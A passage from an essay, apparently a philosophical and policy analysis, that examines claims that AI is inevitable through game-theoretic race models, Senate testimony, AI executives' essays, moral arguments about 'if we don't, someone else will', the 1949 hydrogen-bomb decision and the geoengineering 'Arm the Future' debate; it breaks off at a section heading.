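If the payoff for building alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, building is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and refraining is still worth 4p. Refraining would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so even a developer that is certain the other will refrain gets more by building. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers build and get 2 each, whatever they believe. An inevitability claim may describe such a race accurately, but it doesn't cause the race, and convincing the developers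 that the claim is false wouldn't stop it.

| Payoff for building alone | Confidence in the other's restraint that A needs before refraining |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 40% |
| 2 | above 50% |
| 3 | above 67% |
| 3.5 | above 80% |
| 4 or more | no level is enough |

To stop the race in the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. Suppose a government imposes a 1.5-point fine on any developer that builds. Building alone is now worth 3.5 points and building together is worth 0.5. A's best choice again depends on what it expects B to do, and A should refrain if it is more than 50% confident that B will refrain. With a fine above 2 points, A should refrain even if it is sure that B will build.

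Belief in inevitability also stops mattering when the technology is dangerous enough to the developer itself. If, in the original game, refraining while the other built had a payoff of 2.5 instead of 0, because a second builder would mainly add to the danger, each developer would refrain whatever the other did. So an inevitability claim can be self-fulfilling only when the payoffs fall between these extremes.

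### Which game is the AI race?

Much of the recent argument about AI concerns which of these games the developers are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the prisoner's dilemma model to people who want their country to race for AGI, and argue against it. They concede that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and point out that a state can influence whether its opponent races. The two-developer game leaves out this influence by treating p as something A can only guess at.

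*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, answers the claim that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is unfortunate but inevitable. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race would be so dangerous that it resembles the original game above, which they call a trust dilemma.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate the boundaries between such games. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. When the states are evenly matched and the winner takes all, the model's formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the loss is more than about 8.9 times that value, both states pause whatever each expects the other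 to do. Between those figures, each should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.

Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. When they double the model's measure of uncertainty, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes stable at much lower stakes. But this measure controls only how reliably the faster state wins. In the formulas, one of the two states always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause. The result therefore shows that states in the model race more readily when they are confident that speed will bring victory, which is different from believing that superintelligence is inevitable.

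Firms may face a similar choice. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low. When it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. Both are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, so the firms' expectations can determine which one occurs. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves nearly as fast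 as the firms can.

These models show that belief in inevitability could cause a race, but not that it is causing one now. Whether it is depends on how the leaders of firms and states value victory and catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits in a catastrophe, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

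### What someone must assume to call AGI inevitable

Fisher and Severini think that believing AGI is inevitable does intensify the race to build it. They draw on Vinge's 1993 argument that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because there was so much to gain. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. They offer no evidence of how much the belief has changed anyone's behaviour, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would not change behaviour at all.

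They do set out what a person must assume to expect AGI soon:

- Intelligence can exist outside biology, and people would be able to recognise it.
- Technological change works in much the same way over very long periods, so the past is a guide to the future.
- Progress will continue exponentially, and will not slow down as each new advance becomes harder to make.

To call AGI inevitable, a person must be certain of all three assumptions. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the combination only 73%. To be 99% sure of the combination, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

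The third assumption is stronger than the weak inevitability claim needs. Fisher and Severini describe a "steady-state" world in which new ideas just keep pace with new obstacles, and progress in that world could still reach AGI, but later. The first assumption has become easier to accept since they wrote in January 2025. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof does not refute philosophers such as John Searle, who deny that a machine could have genuine intelligence, but we can forecast what machines will be able to do without settling that question.

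### How witnesses and executives use the claim

Leach studied the claim in six Senate hearings, where the listeners had the power to act on it. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and coded passages of one to six lines by theme. Three themes kept recurring, often in the testimony of industry witnesses and then in the senators' remarks: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies advance the nation's values by building it.

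Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented two options at the first hearing. His company could release its systems step by step, so that people and institutions had time to adjust, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention not building it. Leach also found that senators often dropped witnesses' caveats. Altman had said that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing Senator Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

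Appeals to national values matter to the game as much as claims of inevitability do. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. A listener who shares that worry will put a lower value on refraining while China builds. If the listener also believes that AI is inevitable, they will doubt that China would refrain. Together the two beliefs make a strong case for building, and both could be true.

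Leach coded the transcripts alone and presents chosen examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell how often witnesses made each claim. Leach infers from Altman's testimony that he assumed AI was inevitable, but Altman never said so outright. The paper also lists ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, which doesn't match its total of 21 witnesses. And the senators did hear from people who thought a pause was possible. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a 2023 letter asking for one, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause to happen.

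*The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, examines two essays that AI executives published in the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that each writer distances himself from the hype about AI and then makes sweeping predictions, presents AGI as the next step in human history, admits risks but doesn't adjust his forecast for them, and leaves the impression that companies like his own are indispensable.

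The case for the second move is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, but he writes that the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", all of which people must choose to supply. The passage that Barkett quotes from Amodei is about the spread of democracy and the rule of law, which Amodei describes as a statistical tendency, with the qualifier "if not inevitably". Barkett acknowledges that two essays cannot show whether readers were persuaded. But persuasion may matter a lot, because research on expectations that Barkett cites has found that promises about a technology attract the money and staff that help to fulfil them.

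### The moral criticism

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a well-known moral case against inevitability claims in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He called the idea that technology decides its own course, and that individuals are powerless to intervene, a "self-fulfilling dream from which we must awaken". He feared that governments and large organisations would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations. To answer this fear by saying that such systems are inevitable, he wrote, is to surrender one's humanity. He thought that this answer must rest either on a conviction that society has already lost control of its technology or on the "thoroughly immoral position" that someone else will do the work anyway.

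Weizenbaum also thought that taking a technology for granted narrows the questions people ask. An ordinary person might ask whether anyone needs a large data bank, while someone who takes it for granted asks only how to make it safe. In a 1976 book, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves believers of responsibility. He added, "But in fact there are actors." The newsletter's own complaint is that people who profess to find AI inevitable spend a great deal of money and influence to make sure it arrives. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a company can be certain that somebody will sell AI to universities and still work hard to be the one that does.

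Eisikovits asks listeners to notice who is claiming inevitability, since AI companies make money from the technology's adoption. He takes the military version of the argument more seriously and grants that the United States has a real reason not to fall behind China and Russia in autonomous weapons. But he worries that people who fully accept this reasoning will stop looking for agreements with adversaries to limit such weapons, and may overlook the poor countries where the major powers could use them. The game supports his worry about agreements, because a developer that has settled on p = 0 has no reason to find out whether it could raise p.

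### What the critics have to answer

A forecast can be true even if the forecaster profits from it. A vaccine maker gains if people believe its prediction of a bad flu season, but the prediction may still be correct. The forecaster's interest justifies checking the evidence but not rejecting the conclusion, and Barkett says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

Rejecting a true forecast can also do harm, because people who don't expect a technology won't prepare for it. Speech recognition is now a standard feature of mobile phones. A legislator who had accepted in 1972 that it was coming would have had decades to write rules about listening to private conversations. Neither of Weizenbaum's explanations for why people call a technology inevitable fits this legislator, who doesn't build the system or approve of it.

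Sceptics have made mistakes too. Fisher and Severini recount that Theodore Modis, a critic of forecasts of endless exponential growth, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Eisikovits supported his doubts about AI with a July 2024 report, now badly out of date, that AI had had almost no economic impact.

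This is a good defence of making forecasts, but it doesn't require calling the technology inevitable. Suppose that precautions cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 if the technology arrived. They are worth taking if the chance of arrival is above 10%, so a forecast of 20% is enough to justify them. Even a careful forecast can contribute to a race. In the original game, a developer will build if it honestly estimates a 40% chance that the other will. Preparing for a technology may also encourage its development, a worry that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner has raised about climate engineering.

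Making a forecast conditional reduces the problem. "They will build it unless we both agree to stop" contains the same warning as "they will build it", but adds what could prevent it.

The defence is also weaker when the people building the technology use it. An outsider who says that OpenAI will build AGI is predicting what other people will do. When the company's chief executive says so, he is partly announcing a plan, which he could change. His forecast may be accurate, but he cannot use it to excuse the decisions that make it accurate. Weizenbaum's remark about actors still holds despite the reply, at least when the speaker is one of them.

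In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly questioned the assumption of inevitability. He wrote on X on 22 November that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. But he criticised a "lazy" way of thinking in the industry, which The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* paraphrases as the view that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is to do it safely. A day later he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces.

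Wang seems to regard the capability as nearly certain, but to think that people can still choose how fast to proceed and how much control to give up. He expects a good outcome to require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path. In the follow-up post, he defended Meta's record, saying it had delayed launching its Muse model for months to work on safety. He also cited a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to build AI that improves itself. That change might suit Meta, which has a vast consumer business, so Eisikovits's question about who is speaking also applies here. A public appeal like Wang's could make rivals more confident that others will hold back, but it would be more effective if he said what Meta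 itself will refrain from doing.

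## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

In the two-developer game, each developer cares only about its own payoff. The game can therefore explain why a developer builds a risky technology, but it cannot show whether building it is wrong. The permissive conclusion is that the developer does no wrong, because somebody else would have built the technology anyway. Philosophers have debated this defence since the 1970s, at first using the example of a single scientist.

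### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, abridged from a 1973 book, describes George, a new chemistry PhD who cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research forward with more zeal.

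Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure those results by the welfare of everyone affected. They would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly than under his rival.

Williams objects that this reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He also rejects two reasons a utilitarian might give for George to refuse the job. The first is the guilt George would feel in it. If that guilt comes from a belief that he did wrong, and by utilitarian standards he did right, then a utilitarian should regard it as irrational and give it little weight. The second is that George would set a bad example by accepting. Williams thinks George is too obscure for that, and that other chemists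 have probably made up their minds already.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams was concerned with the kind of reasoning that leads to the answer, and was not arguing that George must refuse, as readers often assume. By "integrity" he meant a person's ability to act from his own projects and convictions. A utilitarian George would have to set aside his opposition to chemical warfare whenever other people's plans changed which choice had the best consequences, and his duty to take a job he abhors would be stronger the more ruthless his rival was.

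This objection helps explain why George may refuse, but it doesn't show that he would do wrong by accepting. It applies even less to a chemist who never minded chemical weapons.

### Glover on making no difference

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) takes the defence more seriously than most people do. His main example is also a scientist considering work on chemical weapons, who agrees it would be better if his country did no such research. Glover sees why people dismiss the scientist's excuse. There is always someone willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer, so the same excuse would seem to work for them. But he thinks the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

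He separates the claim that an act makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan another raid but have begun to feel moral doubts. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so one bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits go home satisfied that none of them has harmed anyone. The villagers have still lost their lunch, and each bandit has eaten 100 beans, as before.

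Glover concludes that small shares of a harm count. Under his principle of divisibility, when a harm is a matter of degree and a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable amount of it, each act causes a hundredth of that harm. The principle doesn't apply to elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. Glover is also inclined not to apply it when the small contributions don't add up to anything noticeable, as when only one person in the country ignores a request to save electricity.

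The bandit example is a good answer to a firm that says its product adds only slightly to a danger, because every bean a bandit takes is one more bean lost to the village. It doesn't work against a firm that says a rival would do exactly the same in its place. If another bandit were waiting to take whatever the first one left, the first bandit's restraint would save the villagers nothing.

For this harder claim, Glover rejects the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?" He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must include the relevant circumstances. It then becomes something like "What if every qualified biologist accepted a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take?", and the answer is that little would change. Ignoring what others will do can also lead to disaster. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone because the result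 would be good if every state disarmed, and then be destroyed.

Glover thinks a fuller account of the consequences often defeats the defence. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful work, which a candidate who cares less about usefulness might not do. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job in order to do it slowly has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can easily confine that habit to one part of life.

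Glover pays particular attention to "spirals", in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When people start to sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people sell. An act that seems to make no difference may help to start or stop a spiral, though he admits that it is often impossible to say where one begins.

These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover accepts that the balance could favour taking the post if the scientist has little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of finding another job. He would rather accept that result than adopt what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave man can at least keep the lie from coming into the world through him. When refusing leads to a worse outcome, Glover thinks the person who refuses is putting his own clean hands above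 other people's welfare.

Glover's last conclusion is that when the defence succeeds, it may sometimes be better not to say so in public. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, explains that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. George can accept his job quietly, but a firm or government that publicly explains why it is building a dangerous technology gives its competitors the same excuse.

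### What people do together

Glover counts the effects of one person's act. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Derek Parfit (1988) discusses whether we should also count the effects of what a group does. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes him worse off, since he would have died from the other shot. In an earlier book, Parfit had said that the two men harm him together, and that each acts wrongly for that reason. On this view, if two firms each release a harmful product, neither could excuse itself by saying that the other's product would have done the same harm anyway.

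In the draft, Parfit withdraws the idea and says the mistake was his. He now thinks it is enough to ask what each person had reason to expect from his own act. A gunman who doesn't know about the other one expects his shot to kill, so he acts wrongly. If the two men agreed on a plan, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely. In the remaining case, which resembles the permissive conclusion, there is no plan but each man is sure the other will shoot.

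Parfit's answer depends on what a lone refusal would do. In a situation he calls a "flat valley", it would change nothing unless others refused as well. Refusing cannot make the outcome worse and might make it better, so each person ought to refuse if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. In situations he calls "lower peaks", a lone refusal would make things worse, so whether to refuse depends on how likely the others are to do the same.

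A developer that says "our refusal would make no difference" is describing a flat valley, where Parfit's reasoning usually tells it to refuse. The bolder claim, "our refusal would make things worse, because we are more careful than the others", describes a lower peak and is a much better defence, if true. Parfit notes that valleys are seldom flat, because refusing usually has some downside. In George's case, his children would suffer. A profitable firm with other products to sell would find it harder to argue that its losses are a moral reason to go ahead.

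### One's own wrongs and other people's

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) discusses an arms dealer who says that somebody else will sell the weapons if he doesn't. Gardner grants that the amount of arms dealing might hardly change if the dealer disappeared, but he denies that the dealer has made no difference. The dealer has added his own sales and removed those his competitors would have made, and he cannot simply cancel one against the other. He has to answer for his own sales because he made them, but he would be at most an accomplice to his competitors' sales, for failing to prevent them.

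The dealer may still try to justify his sales by pointing to the ones he displaced. Gardner allows this only if the dealer made his sales in order to prevent the others. An ordinary arms dealer sells weapons to make money, so he can't use this justification even if his sales did displace others.

Gardner makes this argument even though he is sympathetic to the view that we should not care more about our own wrongs than about other people's. He thinks preventing a murder is in principle everyone's concern, whoever would commit it, and he argues that a person could be justified in committing one terrible wrong if that were the only way to stop others from committing a hundred. We usually attend to our own wrongs first because we are better placed to prevent them, but this practical reason gives way when someone really is in a position to prevent worse.

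Gardner and Glover would disagree about two dealers who sell the same weapons to the same customers, one for profit and the other to keep a worse dealer out of the market. For Gardner, only the second has a justification. Glover separates judgements of acts from judgements of people, so he could say that both dealers did the same thing but one is a better person. Glover's approach seems more useful for deciding whether a government should allow the sales, since the weapons do the same damage either way. Gardner's is more useful for deciding whether the dealer's own excuse is good.

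### What has to be true

In George's story, Williams simply stipulates that a more zealous chemist will take the job. Outside a thought experiment, somebody has to find out. For the claim of no difference to hold, at least these conditions must be met:

- **The same harm.** The replacement does the work equally well, with as much money behind it, and produces something no less dangerous.
- **The same time.** The replacement starts and finishes when the original person or firm would have.
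- **No influence on others.** Taking part doesn't encourage, finance or teach anyone else, and refusing wouldn't discourage anyone.

Someone who turns down a skilled job is probably rarely replaced by an exact equivalent. Employers normally offer a job to the candidate they like best, so the next one is often a little less able or takes longer to start. The loss may be tiny if there are hundreds of good applicants and large if there are only three. Investors who would back a well-known founder may not back the next person with the same idea.

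Small delays can add up, and when they do, Glover's principle of divisibility applies. If a hundred specialists refused to join a weapons programme and this delayed it by two years, each refusal would account for about a week. A week's delay is small compared with a career, but it may be worth the sacrifice if the danger is great enough.

The influence condition is the hardest for a large developer to meet. A new entrant may raise salaries, attract investors to the field, publish results that rivals can use, or frighten rivals into moving faster. Even if every rival would eventually have built the technology, the entrant may have made it arrive sooner. Glover remarks that dissent by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while most people's dissent gets far less attention. Leading firms and powerful states are closer to Russell's position than to George's.

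### When a whole society makes the argument

Responsible research and innovation is an approach to science policy designed to keep research ethical. It asks, among other things, whether a project is desirable for society. Weckert and colleagues argue that this test lends support to "If we don't do it, others will", and that this is a difficulty for the approach. The support might arise when a country wants the jobs or military strength that a dubious project would bring. Officials can then count these in the project's favour and add that foreigners would face the same danger even if the country held back.

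Weckert and colleagues also complain that the scope of "societal desirability" is unclear. Counting the wishes of people in other countries would make some of these projects look less desirable. It would not by itself answer officials who say those people cannot escape the danger anyway. To answer them, one has to ask whether the country's decision affects what other countries do, a question the United States government had to consider in 1949.

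### The hydrogen bomb in 1949

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The weapon, then called the "Super", would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. The Commission asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. None of the eight members present would endorse the programme, although they gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

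Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They answered the argument that the Soviets might build it anyway by saying that an American programme would not deter them. They also argued that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the President to invite all nations to pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's progress towards a test, even without inspectors.

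The six replied that the United States could live with a Soviet hydrogen bomb because it already had an adequate deterrent. This was a military judgement, and it did not require them to deny that someone else would build the bomb. The reply would be weaker for a technology against which existing weapons gave no protection.

The commissioners split three to two, as their chairman told President Truman in a November memorandum (Lilienthal, 1949, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*). All five accepted that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb in about the time the Americans would need. Three, including Lilienthal, still recommended against building it at that time. Henry Smyth, another of the three, noted that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

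Gordon Dean, on the other side, objected that a public renunciation would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". He and Lewis Strauss suggested approaching the Soviets in secret about arms control, and building the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean was worried that only one side would have the weapon. In that case it would matter a great deal who built it, so his objection differed from the arms dealer's excuse.

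Truman sided with the advocates. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) recounts that he told the Commission on 31 January 1950 to continue its work on the bomb, and ordered an all-out programme six weeks later. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. The United States never tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the American programme may have sped up the Soviet one, because the first test spurred the Soviets on and may have given them useful information. Oppenheimer and the science adviser Vannevar Bush had feared this and wanted to postpone the test. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, told Hirsch and Mathews that three years was about how long he would have expected the Soviets to take to learn from the test and build their own bomb.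 This is expert inference, and how Soviet scientists reached their design is still disputed.

Bethe had also written in 1952 that the successful American design came about through a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had taken a similar course. If he was right, the 1949 forecast that "the Soviets will build it anyway" was less certain than it seemed, at least for that design and that decade. The Soviets did succeed about three years after the American test. They may have learned from it, or Bethe may have overestimated the role of luck. The history cannot show what they would have done if Truman had refused, and Dean's fear of a monopoly went untested because the Americans got there first.

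### "Better us than them"

Some AI companies make a version of Dean's argument. They say that powerful AI is coming, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless or hostile ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out the company's case in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

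Amodei gives the fuller version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He starts from a world in which a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what safeguards they add, how closely they examine their models, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

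Amodei says it does this partly through a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Good practices also attract employees, which puts pressure on competitors. When new recruits say they came because of a particular practice, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

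In Parfit's terms, Amodei is describing a lower peak, where a lone refusal by Anthropic would make the outcome worse. He also calls a pause undesirable, not just infeasible, partly because of the benefits he expects from AI, so proving that AI is not inevitable would rebut only part of his case.

The most direct reply is that another frontier company speeds up the race. Amodei concedes a version of this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends on the numbers, as a small extension of the five-developer example shows.

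Suppose four careless developers each have a 10% chance of success every year, and only the first system matters. A careless developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful firm's would have a 5% chance. If the careful firm joins as a fifth developer, it has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, but the expected wait for the first system falls from 2.9 years to 2.4. If losing this half-year of safety research makes every system a quarter more dangerous, the risk rises to 25% for a careless system and 6.25% for the careful one.

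| What the careful firm does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Stays out, and nobody takes its place | 20% |
| Stays out, and another careless firm takes its place | 25% |
| Joins | 21% |
| Joins, and its example makes the others' systems a tenth safer | 19% |

Joining is clearly better if a careless firm would otherwise have filled the gap, so replaceability matters a great deal to the argument. If nobody would have filled it, joining makes things slightly worse unless the Race to the Top works at least modestly well. With these figures, whether joining helps depends on effects of a few percentage points, and nobody has measured the actual effects.

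Another objection is that every company can make the same argument. Five firms might each enter the race believing they are more careful than the other four. At most one can be right, but all five are now racing. They may also be wrong to treat their rivals' plans as settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races, and the same could be true of firms.

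Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. As head of the company, he is not the best judge of that record, but other people could check much of it. To test the Race to the Top, they could compare when Anthropic and its competitors adopted a safety practice, and see whether practices Anthropic never championed spread just as fast. Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, so one thing to check is when, and on what terms, other companies make similar arrangements. Amodei's story about recruits shows a competitor's interest in a practice, which is weaker evidence than adoption.

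Acceleration is harder to measure. If competitors regularly released models earlier or raised spending in response to Anthropic's models, that would count against the company. But if its staff and investors would otherwise have gone to less careful companies, the field would have moved at much the same speed without it, which would count in its favour. Interviews with those involved might help, though people can't always say reliably what they would have done.

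Gardner's condition suggests also looking at how a company responds when its competitors credibly offer to stop or slow down. Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company that builds mainly because others will should be willing to hold back once its competitors do. If it continues at full speed, it has been relying on some other reason, such as the technology's benefits or profits, and would have to defend its work on those grounds.

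## Whether a society has a duty to prepare

Even a company that holds back may still have to prepare for what others build. Written out in full, the argument for the preparatory conclusion runs like this:

1. The technology is likely to arrive.
2. If it arrives while we are unprepared, it will do serious harm.
3. Preparing now would reduce the harm by more than preparing later.
4. Preparing would not do more harm than it prevents, for instance by making the technology likelier to arrive.
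5. We have no better use for the same effort, such as preventing the technology.
6. We owe it to the people at risk to reduce the harm.
7. Therefore, we must prepare.

An inevitability claim supports this argument by guaranteeing step 1 and by ruling out prevention, the main rival to preparation in step 5, since nobody can prevent what is inevitable. A speaker who weakens "inevitable" to "likely" keeps step 1 but has to explain why preparation is a better use of effort than prevention.

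Philosophers have worked out this reasoning in most detail for climate engineering, especially stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would spray tiny particles, usually of sulphur, that reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth quickly, as a large volcanic eruption does. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped.

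In this debate, people expect countries to keep emitting too much carbon dioxide regardless, and they propose the risky technology as preparation. The case for research is therefore a case for anticipatory development.

### The Arm the Future argument

Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, made the case in 2006. He thought that cutting emissions was by far the best policy, but he called the hope that the world would now act decisively "a pious wish". Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, names this line of thought the Arm the Future argument and breaks it into nine steps:

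1. Cutting global emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on this in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect them to do better soon.
4. Unless they do, people may at some point, probably fifty years or more from now, have to choose between catastrophic climate change and geoengineering.
5. Both are bad options.
6. Geoengineering is the less bad of the two.
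7. So if we have to choose, we should choose geoengineering.
8. Unless serious research starts soon, we will not be able to choose it.
9. So we need to start the research now.

Steps 2 and 3 are forecasts that governments will keep failing, and step 4 is only the claim that the emergency *may* come, so no step is a claim that anything is inevitable.

Gardiner thinks the Arm the Future argument is better than two others because it starts from the premise that geoengineering is bad and still gives a weighty reason to study it. Some economists recommend aerosols because they are cheap, but their estimates cover mainly the cost of delivering the sulphur, and Gardiner replies that nobody decides on brain surgery by the price of the knife. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, favoured research partly because he thought knowledge was worth having for its own sake.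 Gardiner answers that research budgets are limited, so one project displaces another, and that some knowledge, such as the cheapest way to commit genocide, is not worth seeking.

### Where Gardiner attacks it

Step 4 picks out one emergency, and Gardiner asks why we should plan around that one. Perhaps no one is likely ever to face exactly these two options, and some other emergency may matter more. A government could just as well prepare for a decade of failed harvests by storing grain.

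The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that research will not affect whether the emergency happens. Many people fear that it will. If politicians expect a technical remedy, they may cut emissions even less (the problem of moral hazard), in which case the research will have helped to make steps 3 and 4 true. Gardiner calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also worries that a research programme would gather momentum and lead to the use of aerosols even when a better option remained.

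Gardiner's point about other options is an objection to the move from step 8 to step 9. Even if we could not choose geoengineering later without research now, research may still not be the best way to help the people who will face the emergency. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should not stop to ask how he got there, but someone who only expects that children may fall in has time to build a wall around the pond. For the climate, Gardiner suggests a crash programme to produce very cheap clean energy. If the emergency came anyway, a reserve of solar panels or a strong international programme for refugees might help. He also cites the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that technology may change so much in fifty years that today's preparations turn out worthless.

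Gardiner's last challenge concerns the word "we" in step 7. The people who would have to choose geoengineering will live decades from now, while the people failing to cut emissions are alive today, so the present generation would be preparing others for an emergency it caused. Gardiner argues that when someone's moral failure puts others in a terrible position, we don't usually think it enough to offer them a bad way out. The person at fault also owes them help in finding a better one, and compensation if that is costly. The present generation might therefore owe its successors a very large compensation fund, or a refugee programme that amounts to a global safety net. In an extreme case, it might have to try risky geoengineering on itself to spare them. It would owe still more if it had let the crisis grow partly because it knew others would have a remedy.

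This last challenge leaves all nine steps standing. Its target is the idea that research would be enough.

Gardiner doubts that we should accept the defence that research is all that is politically possible. If governments will not cut emissions, adapt, invest in clean energy or pay compensation, it is unclear why anyone should expect them to run a careful research programme. Even if research were all that was possible, governments would be failing so badly that it would be strange to describe the research as doing their duty.

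### The family that arms itself

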